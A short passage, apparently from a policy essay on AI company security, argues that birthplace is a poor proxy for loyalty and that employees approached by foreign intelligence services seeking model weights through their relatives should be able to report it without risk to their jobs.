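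Birthplace is as poor a guide to loyalty in a company as in a clearance decision, and an employer that relied on it could also discourage employees from reporting useful information. A foreign intelligence service that wants model weights may approach an employee through relatives who still live under its government. That employee can warn the company before anything is stolen, but only if reporting the approach doesn't put their job at risk. Companies should promise in writing that it won't, and offer to help the family where they can.
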